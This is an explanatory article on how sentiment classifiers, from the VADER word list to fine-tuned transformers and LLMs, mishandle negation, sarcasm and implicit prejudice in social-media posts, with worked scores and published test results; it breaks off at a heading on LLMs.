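# Sarcasm, Negation and Implicit Prejudice in Sentiment Analysis of Social Media

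## What sentiment classifiers measure and how they work

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of texts as positive, negative or neutral. The earliest programs, which Kumar (2025), in *Evolving techniques in sentiment analysis*, dates to the mid-1990s, searched texts for keywords. Product and film reviews supplied much of the early data. Researchers, companies and governments now run such programs, called sentiment classifiers, over social-media posts to estimate what people think about a medicine, a policy or a group of people. Here are three invented posts of the kind that cause trouble:

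- "Nobody thinks the food here is good."
- "Great, another three hours at the airport."
- "For an immigrant, she writes good English."

VADER, a free program that many social-media studies use, scores posts on a scale from −1 to +1. It gives +0.44 to a complaint about a restaurant, +0.62 to a sarcastic complaint about an airport delay, and +0.44 to a compliment about English that demeans immigrants in general, so it labels all three positive. The first two labels are plainly wrong. The third is a harder case because the post's wording is complimentary, but a positive label does not capture its implicit prejudice, a demeaning view of a social group that a post implies without slurs or open hostility.

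### Sentiment, emotion and opinion

Sentiment, or polarity, is the positive, negative or neutral evaluation that readers take a text to express. Emotion is more specific. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I am furious about the delay", in which the sentiment is negative and the emotion is anger. Sadness and fear would also get a negative label.

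*Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) uses the computer scientist Bing Liu's definition of an opinion. Under this definition, "John dislikes the camera of iPhone 7" contains a holder (John), an entity (the phone), an aspect of it (the camera) and a negative sentiment. A single score for the whole sentence keeps only the sentiment. This does little harm with a product review, where it is clear who is judging what. But a social-media post may quote one person, mock another and mention a third, and its score does not show the author's stance, meaning whether the author is for or against a given target.

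Few researchers state which of these things they mean to measure. In *The Sentiment Problem*, Venkit, Srinath and colleagues (2023) reviewed 189 papers on sentiment analysis and found that fewer than 5% tried to define sentiment explicitly. Of the 60 papers that applied sentiment analysis to a practical question, most often in health or government, 31 explained their framework and 2 defined sentiment. Venkit and colleagues counted eight competing frameworks in the literature. Some treat sentiment as the polarity of the words, others as the author's attitude to a topic, and others as the author's feeling. The post "I'm so sad this lovely clinic is closing" expresses a negative feeling but a positive judgment of the clinic, so without a definition of sentiment nobody can say which label is wrong.

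### Lexicon-based classifiers

A lexicon-based classifier adds up ratings from a word list and adjusts them by fixed rules. To build the list for VADER, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 candidates from older word lists and from social media, including emoticons, slang such as "meh" and abbreviations such as "LOL". Ten paid online raters scored each item from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 items whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters broadly agreed (a standard deviation below 2.5). The average rating was 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

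The raters saw each word on its own, not in a sentence. The instructions asked for the score that "most other people" would choose, because raters in pilot tests agreed more closely with this wording. A rating therefore reflects the sentiment a word usually conveys, so "great" has the same value in the list whether the writer is sincere or sarcastic.

To score a post, the program looks up every word, applies its rules and adds the results into a sum, s. It then turns the sum into a score between −1 and +1, which VADER's documentation calls the compound score:

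compound = s / √(s² + 15)

In *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, Hutto, Klein and colleagues describe the constant 15 as an approximation of the largest expected value. In "The food is good", only "good" has a rating, so s = 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √(1.9² + 15) = 1.9 / 4.31 = +0.44.

Hutto and Gilbert count a score above +0.05 as positive, a score below −0.05 as negative and anything between as neutral. These cut-offs are so close to zero that a sum of 0.2 is enough to make a post positive, and a lone "okay" scores +0.23. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, a study of posts on a social network for AI agents, still used them in 2026. Yet VaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a page of the program's documentation, gives cut-offs of +0.5 and −0.5, which would make "The food is good" neutral. Two teams using different cut-offs can therefore run the same program on the same posts and report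 quite different shares of positive opinion.

Five rules adjust the sum. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words such as "extremely" strengthen a rating. A listed negating word shortly before a rated word reverses its sign. The word "but" halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. In "The food is great, but the service is horrible", the plain ratings add up to 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, a positive result. With the "but" rule, the sum is 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2 and the compound score is −0.49, which matches how most people would read the sentence. Each rule responds to a mark or word in the text, and the airport post contains none of these signals.

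### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. It revises these numbers layer by layer, using all the other words in the text. "Good" can therefore be represented differently in "the food is good" and "nobody thinks the food is good". Whether this difference leads to the right label depends on training, which has two stages.

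In the first stage, pretraining, the network's weights are adjusted until it can accurately predict words hidden from large amounts of raw text. BERT and RoBERTa are the best-known networks of this type. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) notes that RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture but was trained on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. Neither was trained on social media, so other researchers continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 60 million tweets, and the resulting model was consistently better at classifying tweets.

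Only the second stage, fine-tuning, uses labels. Suppose the network gives a tweet a probability of 0.5 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for negative, but a human labeled it negative. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of "negative" for that tweet, and repeats this process over thousands of tweets. The trained classifier then assigns a new post the class with the highest probability. For reviews, the star rating is often used instead of a human label.

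Labelled text is far scarcer than raw text. Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) report in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* that TweetEval, the benchmark whose sentiment portion supplies the labels for a popular Twitter version of RoBERTa, has a little over 150,000 tweets across seven tasks. The network learns whatever regularities in its labelled data help predict the labels. If "great" is sincere in nearly every training tweet that contains it, treating the word as positive usually predicts the right label, and a few sarcastic tweets will barely shift the weights. Poria and colleagues considered it unclear whether these models learn how the parts of a sentence combine into a sentiment or only learn surface patterns.

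### Large language models

With a large language model (LLM), the researcher writes an instruction and the model generates the label as text. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) prints an instruction to analyse the sentiment of an excerpt from a news article, consider the underlying emotions and persuasion techniques such as fear-mongering, and answer with a number from 1 to 5. A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no examples and few-shot if it contains a handful of labelled ones.

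This saves the work of collecting training data, but the wording of the prompt now effectively defines sentiment. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label tweets about science. When the prompt left out the list of permitted categories, the model labeled many neutral tweets positive and a smaller number negative. The study's main conclusion, that most of the tweets were neutral, held with either prompt.

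The choice of model can also affect the results. *Propaganda Forensics* used an LLM and two smaller classifiers to compare two collections of articles. All three rated the same collection as more negative, but only two found a difference in how much of the text was neutral.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with human ones. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 posts are negative. A classifier marks 25 posts as negative and is right about 15 of them.

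- Precision is the share of marked posts that are right: 15 / 25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of truly negative posts that the classifier found: 15 / 20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays low when either precision or recall is low. A classifier that marked all 100 posts as negative would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.60, but the harmonic mean, F1, would be 0.33. When there are several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each and average the results to get macro-F1.

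*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it helps to look at results for each class as well as overall accuracy. With a basic prompt, a GPT model labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative with 91% accuracy. Its accuracy was 62% on SB10k, a set of German tweets with a third, neutral class. The two datasets differ in language, genre and number of classes, so the gap in accuracy has no single explanation. On SB10k, the model found 87% of the negative tweets, but only 41% of the tweets it labelled negative were negative. It mistook neutral posts for hostile ones, so anyone using it to measure hostility would have overestimated it. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the average F1 from 0.61 to 0.69.

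### What VADER's published score covers

Hutto and Gilbert reported an F1 of 0.96 for VADER on tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. The correct answer for each tweet was the mean of 20 raters' scores, so the higher F1 shows that VADER came closer to the group's average than a single rater did. This is less surprising than it sounds, because individual raters' quirks cancel out in a mean, and VADER's word ratings are also means. VADER and individual raters correlated about equally well with the mean intensity of each tweet, at 0.881 and 0.888.

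The test set consisted of 4,000 tweets from Twitter's public timeline, taken at varied times and days, and 200 that Hutto and Gilbert wrote to test grammatical and typographic ways of changing the strength of a sentiment. For example, they included versions of "Yay. Another good phone interview." with exclamation marks, with capitals and with "extremely". This part of the test favoured VADER, because its rules cover these devices and Hutto and Gilbert had used ratings of such variations to set the size of several adjustments.

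The public timeline raises a different problem, because a sample of ordinary tweets contains few uncommon constructions. If 100 of the 4,200 tweets were sarcastic and VADER got every one wrong, its accuracy would fall by 2.4 percentage points. VADER could therefore score 0.96 and still misclassify every sarcastic tweet. The paper has no separate figures for sarcastic or negated tweets that would show how well VADER handled them.

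*From TF-IDF to Transformers*, a comparison of trained models on reviews from May 2026, does split its errors in this way.

In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), the error rate was 7.9% on standard reviews, 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 18.9% on reviews with sarcasm. Models often classify "not without its advantage" as negative. If one review in twenty were sarcastic and the rest standard, the overall error rate would rise only from 7.9% to about 8.5%.

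*A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) cites the 0.96 and 0.84 figures from VADER's 2014 evaluation to support using the program on health posts. The study could not calculate VADER's accuracy on its own data because the posts had no human sentiment labels. When the researchers read through posts by hand, they found some scores that called for caution, in posts that were sarcastic, negated only part of a sentence, or quoted a claim without endorsing it.

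### What recent surveys list as unsolved

Gosai and colleagues report that accuracy on film reviews, the field's oldest test, has risen from about 82% with simple word counts to 97–98% with LLMs. They nevertheless list five persistent problems: first sarcasm and irony, then language that changes between platforms and over time; long texts; bias and opacity; and the computing resources required. They add that accuracy, the usual measure, cannot reveal a failure on sarcasm. A broader survey by some of the same researchers, *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* (De, Gosai and colleagues, 2026), lists domain drift, cultural bias and variability between models as open challenges.

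Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed roughly at human level on sentiment and political stance but worse on sarcasm. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. More recently, Messerschmidt (2026) compared human and LLM judgments of film-review sentences and found that they differed where sarcasm or double negation shifts the sentiment.

Applied researchers often choose their tools as if transformers had solved these problems. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, classified 17,012 app-store reviews with the Twitter version of RoBERTa. They chose it over VADER, arguing that transformers process the whole sentence, "improving robustness to negation, sarcasm, and domain-specific expressions". They checked the model against human labels on 279 reviews. Its accuracy was 75.3% and its macro-F1 0.725, while the two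 human coders agreed on 93.6% of the reviews. Most errors involved the neutral class, which the model assigned to 89 reviews and the humans to 41. Hossain and colleagues did not count errors on negated or sarcastic reviews separately or run VADER on the same sample, so their results do not show whether RoBERTa handled such reviews better.

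## Negation in word-list scoring

VADER scores "Nobody thinks the food here is good" as highly as "The food is good". Word-list programs make mistakes at each step needed to score the first sentence correctly: detecting that "nobody" is a negation, determining that it applies to "good", and calculating how much it changes the word's rating.

### Cues, scope and polarity shifters

A negation cue is a word, phrase or affix that negates. Most English cues are single words, such as "not", "never" and "without", but some are phrases, such as "no longer" and "by no means", or affixes, such as "un-" in "unhappy" and "-less" in "flawless". The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence whose meaning it affects. Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a reviewer who does not like the design of a phone but finds some of its functions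 intriguing. The scope of "not" includes "like" and ends before "intriguing", so a program that reverses the scores of both words will wrongly count the praise for the functions as criticism.

A word list can handle affixal negation by giving words like "flawless" their own ratings. But people keep coining new forms, such as "not-so-nice" and "offensive-less", which Wiegand and colleagues mention. A form that is missing from the list adds nothing to the score.

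Polarity shifters are content words that work like a negation. In *Towards Bootstrapping a Polarity Shifter Lexicon using Linguistic Features*, Schulder, Wiegand and colleagues compare "Peter did not pass the exam" with "Peter failed to pass the exam". Shifters can also make a negative word positive, as in "alleviated her pain". Some are nouns ("downfall") or adjectives ("devoid").

English has only a few dozen negating function words but many shifters. An annotator working with Schulder and colleagues judged 304 of 2,000 randomly chosen verbs, about 15%, to be shifters. Only 53 of the 304 appeared in the Subjectivity Lexicon, a well-known list of positive and negative words, so a program using that list would not rate most of these verbs, let alone treat them as negations. The most complex negation lexicon of the time contained 12 verbal shifters. Schulder and colleagues then trained a classifier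 to find likely shifters among another 8,581 verbs and checked its 1,043 suggestions by hand, which brought the total to 980.

### Early methods

The first machine-learning classifiers for reviews treated a text as an unordered collection of words, so "not" had no connection to the word after it. In 2002 Bo Pang and colleagues tried to restore the connection by adding "NOT_" to every word between a negation word and the next punctuation mark. "I do not like this new Nokia model" became "I do not NOT_like NOT_this NOT_new NOT_Nokia NOT_model". A classifier could then learn that "NOT_like" is typical of negative reviews.

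The gain was negligible. Wiegand and colleagues explain that the classifier treats "like" and "NOT_like" as two unrelated words, so nothing it learns about one helps with the other. It also marks words such as "Nokia", which carry no sentiment, and most marked words occur only once or twice in the training data. The classifiers still did fairly well on reviews, because a long review might contain twenty opinions, with only one or two negated. If a post contains only one opinion, there are no others to offset a mistake.

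Other researchers began with a word list. Polanyi and Zaenen proposed in 2004 that "not" should turn "clever" from +2 into −2, while a weakening word such as "rather" should only reduce "efficient" from +2 to +1. Kennedy and Inkpen tested nearly the same model on whole reviews a year later. They counted a word as negated only if a negating word came directly before it, and even this simple rule helped. Wilson and colleagues looked for negation in the four preceding words. They also checked for negated subjects, as in "No politically prudent Israeli could support either of them", and ignored phrases such as "not to mention", in which "not" does not negate.

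### The reversal and shift rules

Once a program has decided that a cue negates a word w, it needs a rule for the new rating. Two rules are common:

- Reversal: score(not w) = −score(w)
- Shift: score(not w) = score(w) − sign(score(w)) × b

Here sign(score(w)) is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one. The shift rule moves every word's score by the same amount, b, towards the opposite side. The two rules differ most for strong words. If "excellent" has a rating of +0.9, reversal gives "not excellent" a score of −0.9, which would suit "atrocious", while a shift of 0.8 gives it +0.1.

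In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) tested both rules against human judgments of 3,207 terms. About half were everyday words, and the rest were phrases that combined these words with negators, modal verbs such as "might" or degree words such as "very".

People find it hard to place thousands of terms consistently on a numerical scale, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad used best-worst scaling. Raters saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the share of times it was picked as most positive minus the share of times it was picked as most negative, so it lies between −1 and +1. Each term came up in about 80 judgments. A term picked as most positive in 44 of 80 judgments and most negative in 4 would score 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.50. The scores were very stable. When Kiritchenko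 and Mohammad split the answers into two halves, the scores from each half had a correlation of 0.98.

On average, negation lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Scores fell for 264 of the 265 positive words and rose for all 71 negative words. The table applies these averages to words at +0.6 and −0.6 and compares the results with those of the two rules, using b = 0.8 as an example.

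| Rating of the word | Reversal | Shift (b = 0.8) | Average change in Kiritchenko and Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| −0.6 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.19 |

Reversal changes the score too much in both cases. The shift rule does better, but no single value of b fits both positive and negative words. The rule also shifts weak and strong words by the same amount, whereas in the ratings negation moved strong words further than weak ones, though not as far as reversal would.

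The averages also hide a lot of variation. Raters gave "good", "easy" and "better" similar scores, but adding "never" changed "good" from 0.556 to −0.542, "easy" from 0.598 to −0.112 and "better" from 0.486 to +0.666. "Never good" is an almost exact reversal and "never easy" is a shift of 0.71, while "never better" is an idiom for being as good as ever. A formula that uses only the word's rating cannot produce all three results.

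Negators also differ in strength. "Will not be" lowered the scores of positive words by an average of 1.066 across nine phrases, while "never" lowered them by only 0.650 across seven. One of those seven is the idiom "never better". Without it, the average for "never" would be about 0.79, which would narrow the gap by about a third. The word "less" had nearly the same effect as a negator, lowering positive words by 0.835.

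Raters judged these phrases in isolation, so the results cannot show how negation works in a full post. They are still strong evidence against both rules, which fail even on two-word phrases without context. Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that learning the effects from data was more promising than writing fixed rules.

### How VADER handles negation

VADER reverses the rating of a negated word and reduces its size. The code by Hutto and colleagues, as included in the programming library NLTK, checks the three words before each rated word and multiplies the rating by −0.74 for each negator it finds there. In "The food is not good", the rating of "good" changes from 1.9 to −1.406 (1.9 × −0.74), and the sentence scores −0.34.

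This factor would change a word's score from +0.6 to −0.44, not far from the −0.33 in the table. It would change a score of −0.6 to +0.44, more than twice the +0.19 that the human ratings suggest. VADER therefore tends to treat faint praise as real praise. On the *Python Code Example* page of vaderSentiment's documentation, "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores +0.431 and "The book was good" scores +0.4404. Hutto and Gilbert based several of VADER's other adjustments on human ratings, but they did not report a similar test for negation.

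The three-word limit causes a different kind of error. In "I don't think the food is good", the program checks only "the", "food" and "is" for negators, so it misses "don't" and leaves the rating of "good" at 1.9 and the sentence's score at +0.44. It also misses the negation in "Nobody thinks the food here is good", because "nobody" is both too far from "good" and missing from the program's list of negators.

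Hutto and Gilbert wrote that checking the three words before a sentiment word catches "nearly 90% of cases where negation flips the polarity of the text". They based this estimate on 800 tweets that another sentiment program had ranked as the most positive and most negative of 10,000, and such tweets may well express their sentiment more directly than most. The paper does not give the number of negated tweets among the 800, but it was probably small. Reitan, Faret and colleagues found negation in 13.5% of a separate sample of 4,000 tweets (*Negation Scope Detection for Twitter Sentiment Analysis*, 2015). At that rate, the estimate would be based on about 108 negated tweets. The three-word check also misses the negation in Hutto and Gilbert's own example, "The food here isn't really all that great", because "isn't" is four words before "great", and the published code gives the sentence a positive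 score of +0.66.

If the 90% figure is right, the remaining errors would affect only about 1.3% of tweets at Reitan and colleagues' rate. They would still matter, because many would turn a complaint into praise and they would be concentrated among people who complain indirectly.

The list of negators creates further problems. It leaves out "no", "lack" and "fail". "Hardly" and "less" count only as mild weakeners that take 0.293 off a positive rating, so "The food is hardly good" still scores +0.38. The list does include "despite", so "Despite the queue, good food" scores −0.34.

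Exceptions can also cause errors. The code has a special case for phrases such as "never so good", in which "never" strengthens the praise. But part of this exception applies whenever "so" or "this" comes directly before a rated word, even without "never". The program then skips its check of the third word back, so it misses the "wasn't" in "It wasn't quite so good" and scores the sentence +0.62.

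In *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019), a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user objected that VADER scored "Not the worst show I've seen" at +0.51 and "Not the worst ever but definitely worst this year" at +0.88. The first score follows from the −0.74 rule, which gives harsher words more positive scores when they are negated. The second comes from a programming error that is still in the NLTK version. When a word occurs twice, the program uses the position of its first occurrence both times, so the opening "not" reverses both instances of "worst". The complaint is still open, and VADER's own repository was last changed in November 2022, according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, an index of open programming tasks.

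### Cases that no window can settle

A longer window would correct the scores of some of these sentences but cause errors in others. "I don't think the food is good" needs a window of at least five words. In "It's not far and food is good", "not" is also five words before "good" but doesn't negate it. VADER currently scores this post correctly, but a five-word window would make the score negative.

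A negator can also be close to a rated word without negating it. In "The food is not only good, it arrives on time", "not" is two words before "good", so VADER gives this praise −0.34. VADER also misses negators that come later, because it only checks the words before a rated word, so "Good food? Not here." scores +0.44. This is a much bigger problem in German. Wiegand and colleagues point out that German negators often follow the word they negate, as in "Peter mag den Kuchen nicht" ("Peter does not like the cake").

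Understatement is hard to score even when the scope of the negation is obvious. "Not bad" can be warm praise or polite indifference, depending on the writer. Wiegand and colleagues cite Liu and Seneff, who argued that "not bad" is positive but weaker than "good" and estimated the strength of such phrases from online reviews. This gives a better average score but doesn't show which meaning a particular writer intended.

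When two negators apply to a word, VADER multiplies its rating by −0.74 twice, which leaves 55% of the original rating with its original sign. This works for "The plan is not without good ideas", which is mildly positive and scores +0.26. But in several dialects of English, two negative words can express a single negation. "I ain't never had good food here" is a complaint, but VADER gives it the same positive score.

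To handle shifters, a program needs information that neither a window nor a word's rating provides. Wiegand and colleagues discuss the phrase "lack of crime", in which two negative words combine into something positive. A program that adds ratings would rate the phrase as more negative than either word alone. Treating "lack" as a negator would fix this, but not every harmful-sounding verb is a negator. As Schulder and colleagues point out, "abuse our prisoners" stays negative because "abuse" does not cancel anything.

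### Using grammar to find the scope

To decide which words a negation affects, a program can use a parser instead of counting words. A parser works out the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. In "It's not far and food is good", it can separate the two clauses and keep "not" in the first. Wiegand and colleagues report that a method of this kind, tested by Jia and colleagues in 2009, consistently beat a fixed window, a scope that ended at the next evaluative word, and a scope that covered the whole sentence.

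Reitan and colleagues adapted the approach to Twitter. They marked the cues and scopes in 4,000 tweets by hand and used 3,000 of the tweets to train a program that decides whether each word is inside a scope. The program uses the word's distance from the nearest cue, counted both in words and in grammatical links. It found the exact scope for 64.5% of cues in the other 1,000 tweets. Marking everything up to the next punctuation mark, which was still the usual method for tweets, found the exact scope for 43.1%.

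The effect on sentiment labels was smaller. Reitan and colleagues built a sentiment classifier that combined word lists with machine learning and tested it on tweets containing negation. Its average F1 was 0.585 when it ignored negation, 0.644 with the punctuation method and 0.673 with the parser-based method. The punctuation method achieved about two thirds of the parser-based method's gain. On all tweets, with or without negation, F1 was 0.675 with the punctuation method and 0.684 with the parser-based method.

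Better cue detection would not have helped much with scope, because the program still found only 66.3% of the scopes when Reitan and colleagues gave it the correct cues. Recognising cues is also difficult on Twitter. Of the 90 uses of "no" in the tweets, 35 were not negation cues, often because the word was an exclamation, as in "No, I'm not ready yet". People also wrote "dnt", "neva" and "neeeever", which were missing from the program's list. Marking scope is not easy for humans either. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had marked exactly the same scope in 73.8% of cases.

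Whether a negation applies to an evaluation can depend on the verb as well as the grammar. "He doesn't think the food is good" and "He doesn't know the food is good" have the same structure, but the first reports a negative opinion and the second presupposes that the food is good. A program needs information about how "think" and "know" differ, which a parser does not supply.

A good list also helps a great deal with shifters. Schulder and colleagues tested their 980 verbs on 2,631 phrases from product reviews. The task was to decide whether the verb changed the polarity of its noun. A simple rule using the list was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for always answering "no". Most of the remaining errors came from verbs with more than one meaning. For example, "brought down" describes removing something bad in "brought down the tyrant" but inflicting something bad in "brought down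 a curse on the village".

Some negative opinions contain no negation. Wiegand and colleagues give the example of a listener who promises to throw the radio out of the window the next time a certain song comes on. The sentence has no negation cue, no shifter and no obviously negative word, so a word-list program would have nothing to score even if it handled scope perfectly.

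## Negation in trained models, from BERT to current language models

A transformer uses the whole sentence, so VADER's three-word limit does not apply to it. But trained classifiers also mislabel negated sentences, and the most likely reason is their training data.

Fine-tuning trains a classifier to predict labels, and most negations do not change the label. In "I haven't been here before, and the food is good", the negation applies to the visit, so the post is positive with or without it. Suppose 180 of 1,000 training sentences contain a negation, and the negation reverses the sentiment in 45 of them. A classifier that ignores every "not" but is otherwise correct gets only those 45 wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. It can get some of them right by learning common phrases such as "not good" as fixed units, without learning how "not" affects other words. The remaining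 sentences are few and varied, so they have little effect on the weights.

### Sentences that four classifiers got wrong

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) studied what trained classifiers still get wrong by collecting the sentences that all four of their classifiers mislabelled. They used six English datasets: news reports, hotel reviews, film reviews, product reviews, tweets and other short social-media posts. On each dataset they trained a classifier that only counts words, two earlier kinds of neural network (a BiLSTM and ELMo) and BERT. BERT was the most accurate on all six, with accuracy ranging from 53.0% on film reviews (five possible labels) to 84.2% on hotel reviews (four possible labels).

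All four classifiers gave the wrong label to 1,113 of the 7,162 test sentences. When Barnes and colleagues reread these sentences, they judged the dataset's own label wrong in 277 cases, about a quarter. That left 836 sentences, or 11.7% of the test data, of which 324 came from tweets and other short posts.

The researchers then marked what each sentence contained. The table gives their counts for all 1,113 sentences, with examples from their annotation guide. A sentence can count in more than one row.

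| Category | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in the dataset | – | 277 |
| No sentiment | "The president will hold a talk tomorrow." | 214 |
| Mixed polarity | "The plot was nice, but a little slow." | 185 |
| Non-standard spelling | "It was awesoooome." | 180 |
| Desirable element | "It had a pool." | 144 |
| Idiom | "It's not my cup of tea." | 132 |
| Strong sentiment | "It was incredible." | 122 |
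| Negation | "It was not good." | 97 |
| World knowledge | "It was 2 minutes from the beach." | 81 |
| Amplifier | "It was really good." | 79 |
| Comparison | "It was better than the first hotel." | 68 |
| Sarcasm or irony | "I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning." | 58 |
| Polarity shifter | "They denied him the scholarship." | 50 |
| Emoji | ":)" | 46 |
| Modality | "I would have loved the room if…" | 38 |
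| Morphology | "It was un-fricking-believable." | 31 |
| Reducer | "It was kind of bad." | 13 |

Negation appears in 97 of the misclassified sentences and sarcasm or irony in 58, but there are no matching counts for the sentences that the classifiers got right, so error rates cannbe calculated. If sarcasm is much rarer than negation in such texts, the classifiers may well have failed on a larger share of the sarcastic sentences than of the negated ones.

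For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences in a hand-checked sample of 100. No particular negator caused more errors than the others. The distance between the negator and the evaluative word did not explain the errors either, averaging 2.7 words in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 in the correctly classified ones. Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", was more common among the errors (8% against 3%) but rare in both groups.

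The big difference was in whether the negation mattered. In 80% of the correctly classified sentences, the evaluative word was outside the scope of the negation, as in the post about a first visit to a restaurant. This was true of only 25% of the misclassified sentences. To see what these figures imply, suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 negated sentences right:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
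| Negation irrelevant to the sentiment | 64 | 5 | 93% |
| Negation affects the sentiment | 16 | 15 | 52% |

A classifier with 80% accuracy on "sentences with negation" would thus still do little better than chance when the negation matters.

Barnes and colleagues took the difference as a sign that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. The difference could also arise if classifiers take negation into account but often get its effect wrong, since sentences whose labels depend on a negation are harder anyway. The sample is also small. Constructed sentences can test more directly whether classifiers ignore negations, because a researcher can make the label depend on the negation alone.

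### Behavioural tests of fine-tuned classifiers

A behavioural test is a set of simple constructed sentences that checks one ability of a classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and a program for writing such tests. The tester writes a template with slots, such as a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and lists words for each slot. The program then generates every combination, such as "I didn't love the food". The failure rate, the share of these sentences that a classifier labels wrongly, was 76.4% for Google's commercial sentiment service.

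Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on film reviews. The table shows failure rates in percent for five tests, with one example sentence for each.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
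|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
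| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | Negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The sentence about the awful plane comes from a test on which the three services failed 90 to 100% of the time. "Neutral" also counted as correct, so a classifier failed only if it labeled a pleasant surprise negative. RoBERTa did far better than BERT on this test, but it still failed on more than half of the questions answered with "No".

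The high failure rates of BERT and RoBERTa on "This aircraft is not private" have a different cause. Both were trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative, and they failed almost as often on neutral sentences without negation (94.6% and 81.8%).

About 18% of the sentences in the standard film-review benchmark contain a negation, and BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly. Their failures on the constructed sentences support the explanation based on training data. A classifier can score above 90% on real negated sentences because the label seldom depends on handling the negation well.

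The failure rates do not show how often these services mislabelled real posts. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, and some of the test sentences use wording that is rare in real posts, such as "given it's a Tuesday" in a comment about a pilot. The results also date from 2019 and 2020, so they do not measure what the three companies sell now. They do show that ordinary quality control can miss such errors. Microsoft's team already had its own benchmark for negation, yet found many previously unknown bugs after a session of about five hours with CheckList. The tests the team added included one for implicit negation, with sentences such as "I wish it was good".

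CheckList depends on a tester thinking of the right template. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, therefore had an LLM write 100,000 sentences and label them, then ran two fine-tuned classifiers on the same sentences. Annotators examined the 10,000 sentences on which a classifier and the LLM disagreed most, and turned recurring problems into templates. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which scored 91.0% on the standard film-review benchmark, and a large RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment datasets, which scored 92.4%.

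The next table gives their accuracy on some of the templates. Here a high figure is good, unlike a CheckList failure rate.

| Example | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This book is not awful." | Positive | 100% | 100% |
| "This book is not nice." | Negative | 100% | 99% |
| "I don't think this book is awful." | Positive | 47% | 71% |
| "I don't think this book is nice." | Negative | 99% | 100% |
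| "I can't find anything awful to say about this book." | Positive | 6% | 92% |
| "I can't find anything nice to say about this book." | Negative | 89% | 99% |
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 3% | 10% |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | Negative | 45% | 57% |

Both classifiers handled the short form with "not" very well, but in the longer forms they handled negated praise well and negated criticism badly. A classifier would behave this way if it had learned to treat words such as "don't" and "can't" as signs of a negative review. It would then label "I don't think this book is nice" correctly without identifying what "don't" applies to.

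This weakness matters for measuring attitudes to groups, because people often defend others by negating a criticism. "I don't think the new neighbours are rude" has the same form as "I don't think this book is awful". A classifier with this weakness would count some of these defences as hostility.

Because the search started from disagreements, these templates show a classifier's worst failures, not its typical performance. They also show that a larger model with more varied training data can avoid many of these failures. RoBERTa's accuracy on "I can't find anything awful to say" was 86 points higher than DistilBERT's. But when "I was wrong" retracted an opinion without a negation cue, RoBERTa failed too, mislabeling 90% of the retracted criticisms and 43% of the retracted compliments.

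### Large language models on negated sentiment

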